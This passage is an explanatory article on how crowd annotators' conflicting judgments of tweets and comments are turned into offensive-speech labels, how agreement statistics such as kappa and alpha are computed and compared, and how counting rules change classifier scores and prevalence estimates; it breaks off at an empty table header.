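# How crowd disagreement is turned into offensive-speech labels, and what that does to classifiers and toxicity measurements

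## How crowd answers become a single label

An offensive-speech classifier is a program that assigns text, usually a social media post, to a class such as "offensive" or "not offensive". Platforms use classifiers to pick out posts for review or removal. Social scientists use them to estimate how much offensive speech a forum contains when it has too many comments to read. Most of these classifiers are trained on posts that people have already labelled. These people, called annotators, are often crowd workers paid a small sum per page of posts, and several of them usually label the same post.

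Annotators often give different answers about the same post. Two may find a tweet harmless while a third finds it hateful, but standard training methods need one label per post. Label consolidation means combining the annotators' answers into that label before training. The rule used to combine them determines which posts count as offensive, both when the classifier learns and when its makers test it.

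CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing company later renamed Figure Eight, released a dataset that shows each step in turning crowd answers into a single label. *Measuring Offensive Speech in Online Political Discourse* (Nithyanand, Schaffner and Gill, 2017) describes it as 14,500 tweets, each classified by at least three annotators as not offensive, offensive but not hateful, or offensive and hateful. The annotators all agreed on 37.6% of the tweets. For the other 62.4%, about 9,000 tweets, the most common answer became the label, and a confidence score recorded the share of annotators who chose it. Nithyanand and colleagues wanted to detect offensive speech of any kind, so they then relabelled every hateful tweet as offensive.

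| Most common answer | Share of tweets | Approximate number | Label used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not offensive | 50.4% | 7,310 | Not offensive |
| Offensive but not hateful | 33.1% | 4,800 | Offensive |
| Offensive and hateful | 16.5% | 2,390 | Offensive |

As a result, 49.6% of the tweets are labeled offensive. In the last column, a tweet that three annotators found hateful has the same label as one that two found offensive and the third found fine.

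### What the annotators are asked

Before anyone answers a question, the requester (the person who pays for the job) picks the posts and words the options. Small differences in wording can matter later. Tsinghua University's catalogue *Datasets on Crowdsourcing* gives the CrowdFlower options as "contained hate speech", "was offensive but without hate speech" and "was not offensive at all". In that version the hateful option does not mention offence, so counting it as offensive assumes that hate speech is always offensive. Most people would agree with that assumption, but nobody asked the annotators about it.

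Instructions are another choice. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) asked CrowdFlower workers nearly the same question about some 25,000 tweets. They gave the workers a definition of hate speech and a paragraph explaining it, and told them to consider context, since an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. All the tweets contained at least one term from Hatebase, an online lexicon of words that internet users have identified as hate speech. Even so, a majority of annotators chose hate speech for only 5% of the tweets, while 76% were labeled offensive and 16.6% neither. These shares apply to tweets containing lexicon words, and Twitter as a whole would look quite different. Keyword searches like this are the usual way to gather posts. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 hate speech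 datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* and found that 73 used one.

### Offensive, hateful, abusive and toxic

Dataset makers use four main words for the posts they want to find, and they do not use them consistently.

"Hateful" is usually the narrowest label. Davidson and colleagues apply it to language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or aims to derogate, humiliate or insult the group's members. *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification* (2018) quotes another common definition, which also covers hatred of a single person if it is based on an attribute such as race, religion, disability or gender. A slur aimed at one person could therefore be hateful under the second definition but debatable under the first.

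"Offensive" is a broad, vague term that datasets define differently. According to *A Federated Learning Approach to Privacy Preserving Offensive Language Identification* (2024), the offensive class in OLID, a widely used Twitter dataset, ranges from general profanity to hate speech. Davidson and colleagues instead exclude hate speech from the category. A third definition, listed in a comparison of datasets in *Define Your Terms* (2024), covers any post that could be considered offensive to anyone. This sets a low bar, because annotators who take no offence can still imagine someone who would. In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) relay the question "Offensive for whom?" as an objection to the term.

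"Abusive" overlaps heavily with "offensive". The definition of "abusive" in *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification* covers strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language that uses profanity. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, treats "offensive" as the broader term because abuse implies intent, and places hate speech within both. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, defines abusive and offensive language together as one class.

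"Toxic" often refers to a post's effect on a conversation. For Jigsaw, the Google unit behind a widely used set of Wikipedia comments, a toxic comment is one likely to make someone leave a discussion. A 2021 German competition used the word for uncivil communication in general, including sarcasm and accusations of lying. Both definitions appear in *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues, 2023), which compares 23 papers and finds that they contradict one another even about which terms are subtypes of others. Fortuna and colleagues, for instance, treat toxicity as a kind of offensive speech, while Risch and colleagues (2021) do the reverse. The comparison itself confuses two terms, listing as Davidson and colleagues' definition of "offensive" a phrase about harming disadvantaged groups that they had used for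 hate speech.

Labels inside a single dataset can also contradict each other. In the Wikipedia comments, obscenity is supposed to be a subtype of toxicity, yet Fortuna and colleagues found 317 comments labelled obscene but not toxic. Wang and colleagues found no definition at all for 23 of their 135 datasets. Another 71 used an earlier definition, and 41 had a new one. Two datasets may share the word "offensive" and little else, and a classifier trained on one learns that dataset's version.

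### From several answers to one

The platform filters workers' answers before they are combined into a label. According to *Guidelines to Figure-Eight (CrowdFlower) Platform*, the requester supplies test questions, which are posts with a fixed right answer, and the platform mixes them into the work. On jobs with an opening quiz, a worker who fails it earns nothing and cannot try again. If a worker's accuracy later falls below the requester's minimum, the platform removes their answers or marks them as untrusted. Requesters can also screen out workers who choose one option too often. These checks catch people who click at random, but on a question like whether a joke is offensive, they can also remove the answers of people who sincerely disagree with the requester.

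The platform collects three answers per post by default, and an optional setting collects more when the annotators disagree. *HateCheck* (2020), a test suite for hate speech classifiers, reports that 92% of the tweets in Davidson and colleagues' dataset had three annotators and the rest had between four and nine. The platform then weights each answer by the annotator's trust score, which is their accuracy on the test questions, and reports the option with the highest total weight. A label that a paper attributes to "the majority" may therefore come from a weighted vote.

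Requesters can also count the answers themselves. Under a majority vote, a post gets the label that more than half of its annotators chose. Under a plurality vote, it gets the most common answer, even if fewer than half chose it. Many papers call both "majority vote". If three annotators pick three different options, no option has a majority. Davidson and colleagues left tweets without a majority unlabelled, which reduced their sample to 24,802. In the CrowdFlower dataset, the shares of the three labels add up to 100%, so every tweet has a label.

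Researchers then merge classes, treating two answer options as one, but they differ in which classes they merge. *HateCheck* needs to separate hateful tweets from everything else, so it groups the offensive tweets in Davidson and colleagues' dataset with the harmless ones, which leaves 5.8% of the 24,783 tweets in the positive class. *A Federated Learning Approach to Privacy Preserving Offensive Language Identification* groups the offensive tweets with the hateful ones, which puts 83.2% in the positive class by the same counts. Fortuna and colleagues also merge offensive with hateful, but they call the combined class "toxicity".

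Others can revisit these decisions only if a dataset's makers release enough of the voting data. Hugging Face's *Hate Speech and Offensive Language* page for the Davidson data includes the number of votes for each option, so readers can apply a different counting rule. *Public Dataset for "Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior"* (2020), which has about 100,000 tweets, gives the winning label and the number of annotators who chose it, but not how the remaining annotators voted. Tsinghua University lists the CrowdFlower dataset among those without individual answers, so its users have only the labels and confidence scores.

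In the survey by Wang and colleagues, majority vote was the most common way of settling disagreements, used for 48 datasets. Dataset makers brought in additional annotators for 27 datasets, held meetings to discuss disagreements for eight, and discarded posts on which annotators disagreed for nine (some combined methods). A few used other rules, such as labelling a post positive once the number of positive answers passed a threshold. For 31 datasets, nearly a quarter, the makers did not report their method. About half gave no clear account of their quality checks, and for 78 datasets there was no information about who the annotators were. The survey covers only public datasets, so company practice may differ. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) still uses majority vote as the baseline for newer methods.

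Wang and colleagues point out that majority voting assumes that a single true answer exists and is worth having, and that agreement among annotators reveals it. They find a single label reasonable when annotators are applying fixed rules, because a dissenting answer may then be a mistake. When the aim is to record what different people find offensive, a single label discards those differences. The CrowdFlower options involve judging offensiveness, so they look closer to the second case, though a requester could move the task closer to the first by providing detailed guidelines.

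### Training and testing

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples. Its makers turn each post into numbers, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. To build theirs, Nithyanand and colleagues represented each word as a point in a 100-dimensional space in which words used in similar contexts lie close together. They took two lists of hateful and offensive words, 1,122 in one and 422 in the other, and averaged their positions into a single point, the "hate vector". Each tweet's score was the similarity between that point and the tweet's nearest word. A random forest, a method that pools the outputs of many decision trees, then learned from the labels which scores tended to go with "offensive". In ordinary training of this kind, a tweet labelled by a two-to-one vote has as much influence as one labelled unanimously.

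Developers test a classifier by holding back some labelled posts and comparing its outputs with those labels. Nithyanand and colleagues held back 25% of the tweets and reported 89.6% accuracy on them. The labels for both the held-back and training tweets had been consolidated by taking the most common answer and relabelling hateful as offensive. So the 89.6% is the rate at which the classifier matched consolidated labels. If its output matched a lone dissenter's answer instead, that counted as an error, even if the dissenter's answer was the better one.

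Accuracy doesn't show which kinds of errors a classifier makes, so papers also report precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are labelled offensive. Recall is the share of posts labelled offensive that the classifier flags. For example, suppose a test set has 1,000 posts, 496 of them labelled offensive. If a classifier flags 450 posts and 420 of those are labelled offensive, its precision is 420/450, or 93%, and its recall is 420/496, or 85%.

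Suppose the classifier and its 450 flags stay the same, but a post now counts as offensive only if every annotator said so. If 200 posts lose the label, including 150 that were flagged, 296 offensive posts remain, 270 of them flagged. Precision drops to 270/450, or 60%, and recall rises to 270/296, or 91%. Two papers using different counting rules could correctly report these different scores for the same classifier.

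Scores averaged over all classes can hide a classifier's poor performance on a small class. Davidson and colleagues reported overall precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.90, but for hate speech alone precision was 0.44 and recall was 0.61. More than half of the tweets that the classifier called hate speech therefore had a different label. Some of the errors counted against the classifier seemed to be the annotators' mistakes. One tweet labelled as hate speech was a complaint about the racist name of a sports team, and the researchers suspected that annotators had skimmed it and reacted to the slur. They also found a few cases of hate speech that the classifier had caught but the annotators had missed.

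After testing a classifier, researchers run it on posts that no annotator has labelled. Nithyanand and colleagues trained and tested theirs on tweets, then ran it on 168 million Reddit comments. They used the share of comments it flagged to estimate prevalence, the proportion of a collection that is offensive under a stated definition. Their definition includes the three answer options, the most-common-answer rule and the decision to count hateful as offensive.

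## Annotator agreement: how it is measured and why it is low

The annotators of the CrowdFlower dataset agreed unanimously on only 37.6% of the tweets. That percentage is hard to judge on its own, because people who answer at random also agree some of the time, and they agree most of the time if they label almost every post harmless. Researchers therefore usually report chance-corrected agreement, which is agreement beyond what random answering at the same label rates would give.

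### Percentages, kappa and alpha

For two annotators, percentage agreement is the share of posts they labeled the same way. With three or more, some researchers count only unanimous posts, and others average agreement over all pairs of annotators. If only two of three annotators call a post offensive, it counts as 0 under the first method and 1/3 under the second, because one of the three pairs agrees.

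Cohen's kappa corrects the percentage for chance when there are two annotators:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated by multiplying the rates at which the two annotators chose each answer option, then adding up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

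Suppose two annotators, A and B, label the same 100 posts:

| | B: offensive | B: not offensive |
|---|---|---|
| A: offensive | 2 | 4 |
| A: not offensive | 4 | 90 |

Two annotators label the same 100 posts and agree on 92. Each calls 6 posts offensive and 94 not offensive, so chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or 0.887. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), which is about 0.29. If they had instead agreed that 46 posts were offensive and 46 were not, with the same eight disagreements, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.84.

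Fleiss's kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators. Agreement on a post is the share of annotator pairs that chose the same option. If *n* annotators label the post and *n_j* of them choose option *j*, this share is the sum of *n_j*(*n_j* − 1) over all options, divided by *n*(*n* − 1). Observed agreement is the average over all posts, and chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each option's share of all labels. These two values go into the same formula as in Cohen's kappa.

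If every tweet in the CrowdFlower dataset had exactly three annotators and every contested tweet split two to one, observed agreement would be 0.376 + 0.624/3, or 0.58. Chance agreement is 0.39 when estimated from the shares of the final labels instead of the shares of individual answers. These figures give a Fleiss's kappa of roughly 0.3, which three-way splits would lower.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

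alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For unordered options, expected disagreement is how often two answers drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. In the example of 100 posts, 12 of the 200 answers are "offensive", so two random answers differ 11.3% of the time. The annotators differed on 8% of posts, which gives an alpha of 0.29, almost the same as kappa. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) recommends alpha for crowdsourced data because it can handle missing answers, unequal contributions from annotators and graded scales.

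There is no fixed threshold for acceptable agreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a kappa above 0.6 as generally acceptable. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommended at least 0.80, or about 0.67 when tentative conclusions are sufficient.

### When the label is rare

Annotators can agree on a high percentage of items and still have a low kappa, a common result known as the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing it in 1990 and gives an extreme case, with exact agreement of 78.6% and a kappa of −0.11. *AnimalFarm* (2026), an audit of AI-generated images, has a milder case, in which two annotators agreed on whether an image was hateful 96.0% of the time but alpha was only 0.562.

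For offensive speech, the low kappa reflects a real problem, even though the word "paradox" suggests a flaw in the statistic. In the example above, the two annotators agreed on only two of the ten posts that either of them called offensive. Nearly all of the 92% agreement is about harmless posts, which is little help in training a classifier to find offensive ones.

Kappa is unstable when a label is rare. If A and B had each marked as offensive one more of the posts that only the other had marked, they would have agreed on 94 posts instead of 92, and kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54. A kappa from a small sample with few offensive posts could therefore easily have been quite different.

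### Published figures

Most agreement figures for offensive speech are well below Krippendorff's minimum. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2017) and *AustroTox* (Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024) both report alphas just under 0.5. For *Ex Machina*, at least ten CrowdFlower workers judged whether each of about 116,000 Wikipedia comments was a personal attack. For *AustroTox*, students labeled comments from an Austrian newspaper's forum.

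Trained annotators don't necessarily reach much higher agreement. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) hired native or near-native speakers with annotation experience to label 540,000 tweets. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) used experts for two languages and trained students for four others, and the experts did not agree systematically more. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a similar level of agreement for anti-immigrant content on TikTok. Agreement was lowest in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, for which Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) tested both themselves and ordinary internet users on German tweets about refugees.

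Some figures are far higher. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) reports 0.713 for tweets shown with the preceding conversation. Agreement is close to perfect for the Fox News comments in *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (2017) and for the comments in Tulu, a language of southern India, in *Overcoming Low-Resource Barriers in Tulu* (2025).

| Source | Material and question | Annotators per item | Statistic | Agreement |
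|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | German tweets: hate speech, should be banned, how offensive | 25 or 31 internet users | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Ross and colleagues | German tweets: hate speech or not | 2 researchers | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.38 |
| Schouten and colleagues | Reddit comments: possibly toxic or not | 3 experts or students | Fleiss's kappa | 0.42 on average (0.32 to 0.60 by language) |
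| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | TikTok items: anti-immigrant or not | 3 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.43 |
| Wulczyn and colleagues | Wikipedia comments: personal attack or not | At least 10 crowd workers | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 |
| Pachinger and colleagues | Austrian news comments: offensive or not | 2 to 5 students | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Tweets: hateful, offensive or neutral | 3 trained speakers | Fleiss's kappa | 0.50 overall (0.36 to 0.65 by language) |
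| *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* | Tweets with context: abusive or not | Several crowd workers | Free-marginal kappa | 0.71 |
| *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* | Fox News comments: hateful or not | 2 who had practised together | Cohen's kappa | 0.98 |
| *Overcoming Low-Resource Barriers in Tulu* | Tulu comments: offensive language | 3 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.98 |

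### Why the figures are not comparable

The last column is not a reliable way to rank datasets, partly because the statistics correct for chance in different ways. Free-marginal kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of options (0.5 for two options), however rarely annotators use one of them. The example with a Cohen's kappa of 0.29 has a free-marginal kappa of 0.84.

The same correction inflates the 0.71 in the table, which corresponds to 85.6% agreement. If 10% of the individual answers were "abusive", that level of agreement would give a Fleiss's kappa of about 0.2. If 15% were, the kappa would be about 0.44, in line with most of the other datasets. The 92% agreement that Davidson and colleagues reported for their tweets is on yet another scale. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to these statistics, repeats the complaint that many dataset papers report kappas without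 taking label imbalance into account.

Finer categories tend to lower agreement because they give annotators more ways to differ. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) measured this on a related task, deciding whether hateful posts contain claims worth fact-checking. Alpha was 0.537 with three classes and 0.570 when two of them were merged using the same answers.

The choice of posts affects agreement at least as much. Annotators found personal attacks in 0.9% of a random sample of Wikipedia comments, so Wulczyn and colleagues added comments by blocked users, 16.9% of which were attacks. The alpha of 0.45 is for the combined set. Pachinger and colleagues picked comments across a range of scores from Perspective API, Jigsaw's automatic toxicity scorer, and included every comment that scored above 0.9. A collection can also consist of easy cases. Annotators for *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of tests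 in Southeast Asian languages, agreed almost perfectly on items that had earlier received unanimous answers.

Some researchers also raise agreement before they measure it. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022) repeatedly discarded the answers of the annotator with the lowest estimated competence until agreement was "substantial". Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings of their question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Pachinger and colleagues corrected implausible annotations on 390 posts before calculating alpha. All three steps may improve the data, but the resulting figures don't show how much annotators would have agreed without them.

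### More annotators, less unanimity

Adding annotators does not automatically lower kappa or alpha, which average over pairs, but it does make unanimity less likely, because each additional person may dissent. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2021), in *The Problem of Majority Voting in Crowdsourcing with Binary Classes*, measured this effect with 3,000 crowdsourced labels for online hate. Full agreement fell steadily from 28.4% of items with three raters to 19.5% with nine.

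Three people choosing at random between two equally likely answers would all agree on 25% of items, so 28.4% is barely better than chance. Nine such people would all agree on only 0.4%, so 19.5% is far above chance. About a fifth of the items were clear enough for nine people to give the same answer, which a test with three raters could not have shown.

Salminen and colleagues also found higher agreement with ten raters than with any other number. This presumably refers to one of their other measures, which included Krippendorff's alpha, because adding raters to the same group can't make a split vote unanimous. Even with ten raters, 4.11% of items ended in a tie. They recommend having five or more people label a small sample to see whether agreement holds up before relying on three for the rest.

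### Four causes of disagreement

A low alpha could come from annotators who weren't paying attention or from careful annotators with different views, and we need other evidence to tell which.

The clearest sign of **carelessness** is a wrong answer to a question whose answer nobody could seriously dispute. Wulczyn and colleagues required at least 70% accuracy on test questions, which removed about the worst 2% of workers. Tonneau and colleagues put four clear positives in every batch of 2,500 tweets and made annotators redo the batch if they missed any. These checks catch blatant inattention but not occasional slips.

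Asking annotators to label the same post twice can help explain why they disagree. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes comparing people's agreement with themselves to their agreement with others. An annotator who differs from the group but gives the same answer weeks later probably holds a different view, while one whose answer changes was either careless or found the post hard. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) notes that people's judgments are rarely consistent over time, so this comparison needs some caution. Few researchers have run this check, and *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports finding no earlier hate speech work that had.

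If unclear instructions cause low agreement, clearer ones should raise it on the same posts. Ross and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 56 people to label 20 tweets with or without Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. The definition did not consistently raise agreement, although people who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who did not.

That result suggests that a short definition won't fix low agreement, but thorough training still might. The two people who labelled the Fox News comments discussed the task and practised before reaching a kappa of 0.98, and the researchers credit the discussions for the high agreement. However, two people who talk at length may learn each other's habits. A better test would be whether a third person, given only the written guidelines, agreed with them equally often.

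**Missing context.** A reply that looks like an insult may be a joke between friends or a quotation of someone else's insult. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, crowd workers labelled 8,018 tweets both with and without the surrounding conversation, using the same guidelines. The share labelled abusive was 18% without context and 10% with it. Context changed the labels, but this comparison doesn't establish how much disagreement it removes. Schouten and colleagues showed their annotators the preceding comments and got a kappa of only 0.42.

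Two annotators can understand a post in the same way but have different thresholds for labelling it offensive. One sign of this is an annotator who consistently flags more than the others. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, one annotator labelled 34–37% of items anti-immigrant, while the other five labelled 16–29%. In the pilot, all six labelled the same 200 items, so the gap did not come from differences in the posts they received.

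Agreement can be low even when annotators differ only in how offensive a post must be before they flag it. Suppose two annotators rank all posts in the same order of offensiveness, but one flags the top 35% and the other the top 20%. They agree on 85% of posts, chance agreement is 59%, and kappa is 0.63. That is below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions, even though neither annotator has made a mistake.

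If thresholds are the problem, disagreement should also be concentrated among borderline posts. *Online hate ratings vary by extremes*, an analysis of 5,665 ratings of 1,133 comments, found the least agreement on moderately hateful comments. Results from Ross and colleagues also support the threshold explanation. Individuals agreed poorly, but the share of people who called a tweet hate speech was strongly correlated between the group given a definition and the group without one (0.895), so the groups largely agreed on which tweets were worse.

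### How common each cause is

Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, made the most direct attempt to count the causes of annotator disagreement. A linguist assigned a likely reason for the disagreement over each of 2,574 tweets about covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. Five crowd workers had labelled each tweet.

| Assigned cause | Tweets | Share |
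|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity, such as political views or tolerance of swearing | 1,699 | 66.0% |
| Ambiguity, such as sarcasm or metaphor | 503 | 19.5% |
| Missing information | 360 | 14.0% |
| Sloppy annotation | 12 | 0.5% |

Only a tiny share of the disagreements was put down to sloppiness, partly because quality control was strict when the tweets were first labelled. A less careful project would probably have a larger share. There is no category for unclear instructions, and a rule on swearing, for example, might have prevented some of the disagreements listed under subjectivity.

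The bigger weakness is that the linguist had to guess the reasons for disagreement from the tweets, without asking the annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, similarly criticizes the scheme for inferring personal bias from a tweet's divisive topic. About 40% of the tweets seemed to have more than one cause of disagreement, but the counts include only the first. A second linguist who classified 200 of the tweets agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.591, somewhat higher than the agreement among the annotators.

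Schouten and colleagues asked annotators to review their own answers alongside the others' answers and classify the disagreements. Many answers turned out to be compatible. For example, one person had described a comment as criticism of Turkey's president and another as criticism of his government, and both were right. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that annotators disagreed but accepted the other reading as valid. Errors affected between 2% and 21% of comments, depending on the question. But the exercise covered only 47 English comments that everyone already agreed were toxic, and the questions were about what each comment implied, so we can't use the results to explain why annotators disagree about whether a comment is toxic.

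### Error to remove or information to keep

Many researchers regard disagreement as measurement error. They assume that the definition or policy gives each post a correct label, even if some annotators miss it. They also assume that annotators are interchangeable, so a different answer from one of them reflects that person's attention or training, not the post. Finally, they argue that a classifier needs consistent labels to learn from and can't be expected to match labels more reliably than people match one another. If all this is true, the sensible response is to write better guidelines, train annotators, remove careless ones and settle the remaining disputes.

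The premises are plausible for tasks like the one Tonneau and colleagues set, which was to find out whether Twitter enforced its own policy. An annotator who finds a tweet deeply upsetting should still label it "not hateful" if the policy doesn't cover it. When a tweet had no majority label, their annotators discussed it until they reached a final one, and the first author checked every tweet that anyone had labeled hateful.

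The opposing argument is that a post doesn't always have one correct label, because whether it is offensive depends partly on who reads it, so two sincere answers can both be right. The argument also assumes that the differences follow a pattern and would appear again if the same people were asked, since otherwise there would be nothing to learn from them. Finally, it assumes that the pattern is useful. For example, a platform may want to know that a joke offends a third of its readers, even if most don't mind. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) defends this view for offensive language, partly on the evidence that low-agreement labels are more useful for training than random ones. It accepts that disagreement about grammatical categories more often comes from unclear guidelines.

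The dispute mostly depends on the distinction Wang and colleagues draw between applying fixed rules and recording opinions. Someone applying a policy would take an alpha of 0.45 as a warning that the labels are unreliable, while someone studying opinions would take it as a finding about the population. Wulczyn and colleagues partly hold both positions. They chose their wording to maximise agreement and used alpha to check quality, but they also argue that a comment may have no single true class.

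For projects that have already screened out careless workers and left annotators to use their own judgment, the evidence on causes favours the second argument. But not every dissenting answer is valuable, and marking a harmless tweet about art as offensive is a mistake on either view. *Handling Disagreement in Hate Speech Modelling* describes an annotation procedure designed to separate real disagreement from spurious differences, partly by collecting information that could explain an annotator's opinion.

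The CrowdFlower dataset lacks individual answers, so its users can't check whether a dissenting annotator also got obvious cases wrong or just had a lower threshold for calling something offensive.

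## Majority vote and other counting rules

Anyone with the individual answers can count them in several ways. Suppose five annotators each label a post "offensive" or "not offensive". Under an any-vote rule, one "offensive" answer is enough to label the post offensive. A majority vote needs three, and a unanimity rule needs all five. Under an asymmetric rule, one label needs more votes than the other, and a post that reaches neither number gets no label. Pachinger and colleagues used the asymmetric rule in the table for AustroTox, their dataset of Austrian newspaper comments.

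| "Offensive" answers out of five | Any-vote | Majority | Unanimity | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not offensive | Not offensive | Not offensive | Not offensive |
| 1 | Offensive | Not offensive | Not offensive | Not offensive |
| 2 | Offensive | Not offensive | Not offensive | Discarded |
| 3 | Offensive | Offensive | Not offensive | Offensive |
| 4 | Offensive | Offensive | Not offensive | Offensive |
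| 5 | Offensive | Offensive | Offensive | Offensive |

Some researchers use "unanimity" to mean keeping only the posts on which everyone agreed and discarding the rest. The rule in the table instead keeps contested posts in the dataset and labels them "not offensive".

The same comments can have different labels even within one project. *Detecting Sexism in German Online Newspaper Comments with Open-Source Text Embeddings* (2024) describes an entry to a competition in which entrants had to predict whether a majority of annotators had called each comment sexist, whether at least one had, and whether all had.

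### Pluralities and ties

A plurality vote can differ from a majority vote only when there are more than two options, and even then it often doesn't. With three options, as in the CrowdFlower dataset, three annotators can split 3-0, 2-1 or 1-1-1, and five annotators lack a majority only when they split 2-2-1. With either number of annotators, an option that leads outright also has a majority. The rules first differ with four annotators, when a 2-1-1 split produces a plurality winner but no majority.

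With three or five annotators, the important choice is how to handle ties. Davidson and colleagues left tied tweets unlabelled, while the organisers of the German competition accepted either answer as correct. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd* (2026), which combines labels from language models instead of people, breaks ties by the alphabetical order of the label names. Under that rule, if the CrowdFlower classes were called "hateful", "not offensive" and "offensive", every three-way tie would become "hateful".

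Even-sized panels produce more ties. A sixth annotator can turn a 3-2 vote into 4-2, which keeps the same label, or into 3-3, which leaves the post without a majority. Hovy et al. (2013) found in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* that the accuracy of majority voting levelled off or fell when they went from an odd number of annotators to an even number.

### The AustroTox rule

Between two and five students labelled each AustroTox comment, so the rule has to work for panels of different sizes. If *o* is the number of "offensive" votes and *n* the number of "not offensive" votes, a comment is:

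- offensive if *o* is at least 2 and *n* is at most two-thirds of *o*
- not offensive if *n* is at least 2 and *o* is at most half of *n*
- discarded otherwise

Pachinger and colleagues wanted the rule to favour sensitivity by requiring fewer votes to label a comment offensive than to label it harmless. With five annotators, an offensive label takes three votes and a harmless one takes four.

Like a majority vote, this rule requires three of five annotators to find a comment offensive, so it doesn't label any additional comments offensive. It removes the comments that two of five annotators found offensive, which a majority vote would have labelled not offensive, and this raises the offensive share of the dataset. With three annotators, the rule gives the same labels as a majority vote, because one "offensive" vote is exactly half the number of opposing votes and the comment counts as not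 offensive. The finished dataset has 1,818 offensive comments and 2,744 others.

### How far the rule moves the count

The data behind *Agreeing to Disagree* show how much the choice of rule can matter. Five crowd workers labelled each of 10,753 tweets about covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter as offensive or not. The researchers had drawn these tweets from a pool of about 400,000, and they estimated how workers would have voted on the whole pool. They also collected five new labels for each of 1,173 test tweets from OffensEval, a competition in detecting offensive language.

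| "Offensive" votes required | 10,753 labelled tweets | Projection to 400,000 tweets | 1,173 OffensEval tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65.9% | 34.9% | 35.6% |
| At least 2 | 46.9% | 19.4% | 29.8% |
| At least 3 (majority) | 31.3% | 11.4% | 25.2% |
| At least 4 | 18.4% | 7.0% | 20.2% |
| All 5 | 8.1% | 3.4% | 11.3% |

Depending on the counting rule, the same answers could lead a researcher to report that two-thirds of the labelled tweets are offensive, or only one in twelve. A majority vote would give 31.3%. The AustroTox rule would give 37.1% because it would discard the 1,673 tweets with exactly two "offensive" votes.

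The labelled tweets and the projection differ because the researchers did not pick tweets at random. They first ran five classifiers, all trained on an older dataset of abusive tweets, over the whole pool. The classifiers agreed on about 92% of the tweets and disagreed on the other 8%. The researchers then chose equal numbers of tweets on which the classifiers had voted 5-0, 4-1 and 3-2, half of them predicted offensive and half not. As a result, the classifiers had disagreed on about 63% of the tweets that annotators saw, compared with 8% of the pool. Apparently offensive tweets were also far more common than in the pool.

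To undo this, the researchers grouped the pool by how the classifiers had voted and assumed that annotators would find unlabelled tweets in each group offensive at the same rate as labelled ones. Of the 1,925 labelled tweets that all five classifiers had passed as harmless, a majority of annotators found 74 offensive, or 3.8%. Of the 2,097 that all five had flagged, a majority found 1,449 offensive, or 69%. The projected offensive share of the pool is low, at 11.4%, and depends heavily on those 74 tweets, because most of the pool consists of tweets that all five classifiers passed. The pool contains only tweets with chosen keywords and hashtags, so this figure is not an estimate for Twitter as a whole.

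The counting rule matters less for the OffensEval tweets. Requiring five votes instead of one cuts the offensive share by a factor of about three, compared with eight for the labelled tweets and ten for the projection. More of the OffensEval tweets were clear cases, and the annotators' instructions also classed profanity as offensive, which removes one common source of disagreement.

### How stable a small panel is

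A contested post's label also depends on which annotators happened to see it. Suppose 40% of all possible annotators would call a post offensive, and a requester draws three at random. The chance that exactly two call it offensive is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6, or 0.288, and the chance that all three do is 0.4³, or 0.064. The majority label therefore has a 35% chance of being "offensive", although most possible annotators would disagree. With five annotators, the chance is 32%.

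If a second requester draws three new people for the same post, the chance that one panel labels it offensive and the other doesn't is 2 × 0.352 × 0.648, or 46%. If each label were decided by a coin toss, the chance would be 50%.

| Share of possible annotators who find the post offensive | Panel of 3 says "offensive" | Two panels of 3 disagree | Panel of 5 says "offensive" | Two panels of 5 disagree |
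|---|---|---|---|---|
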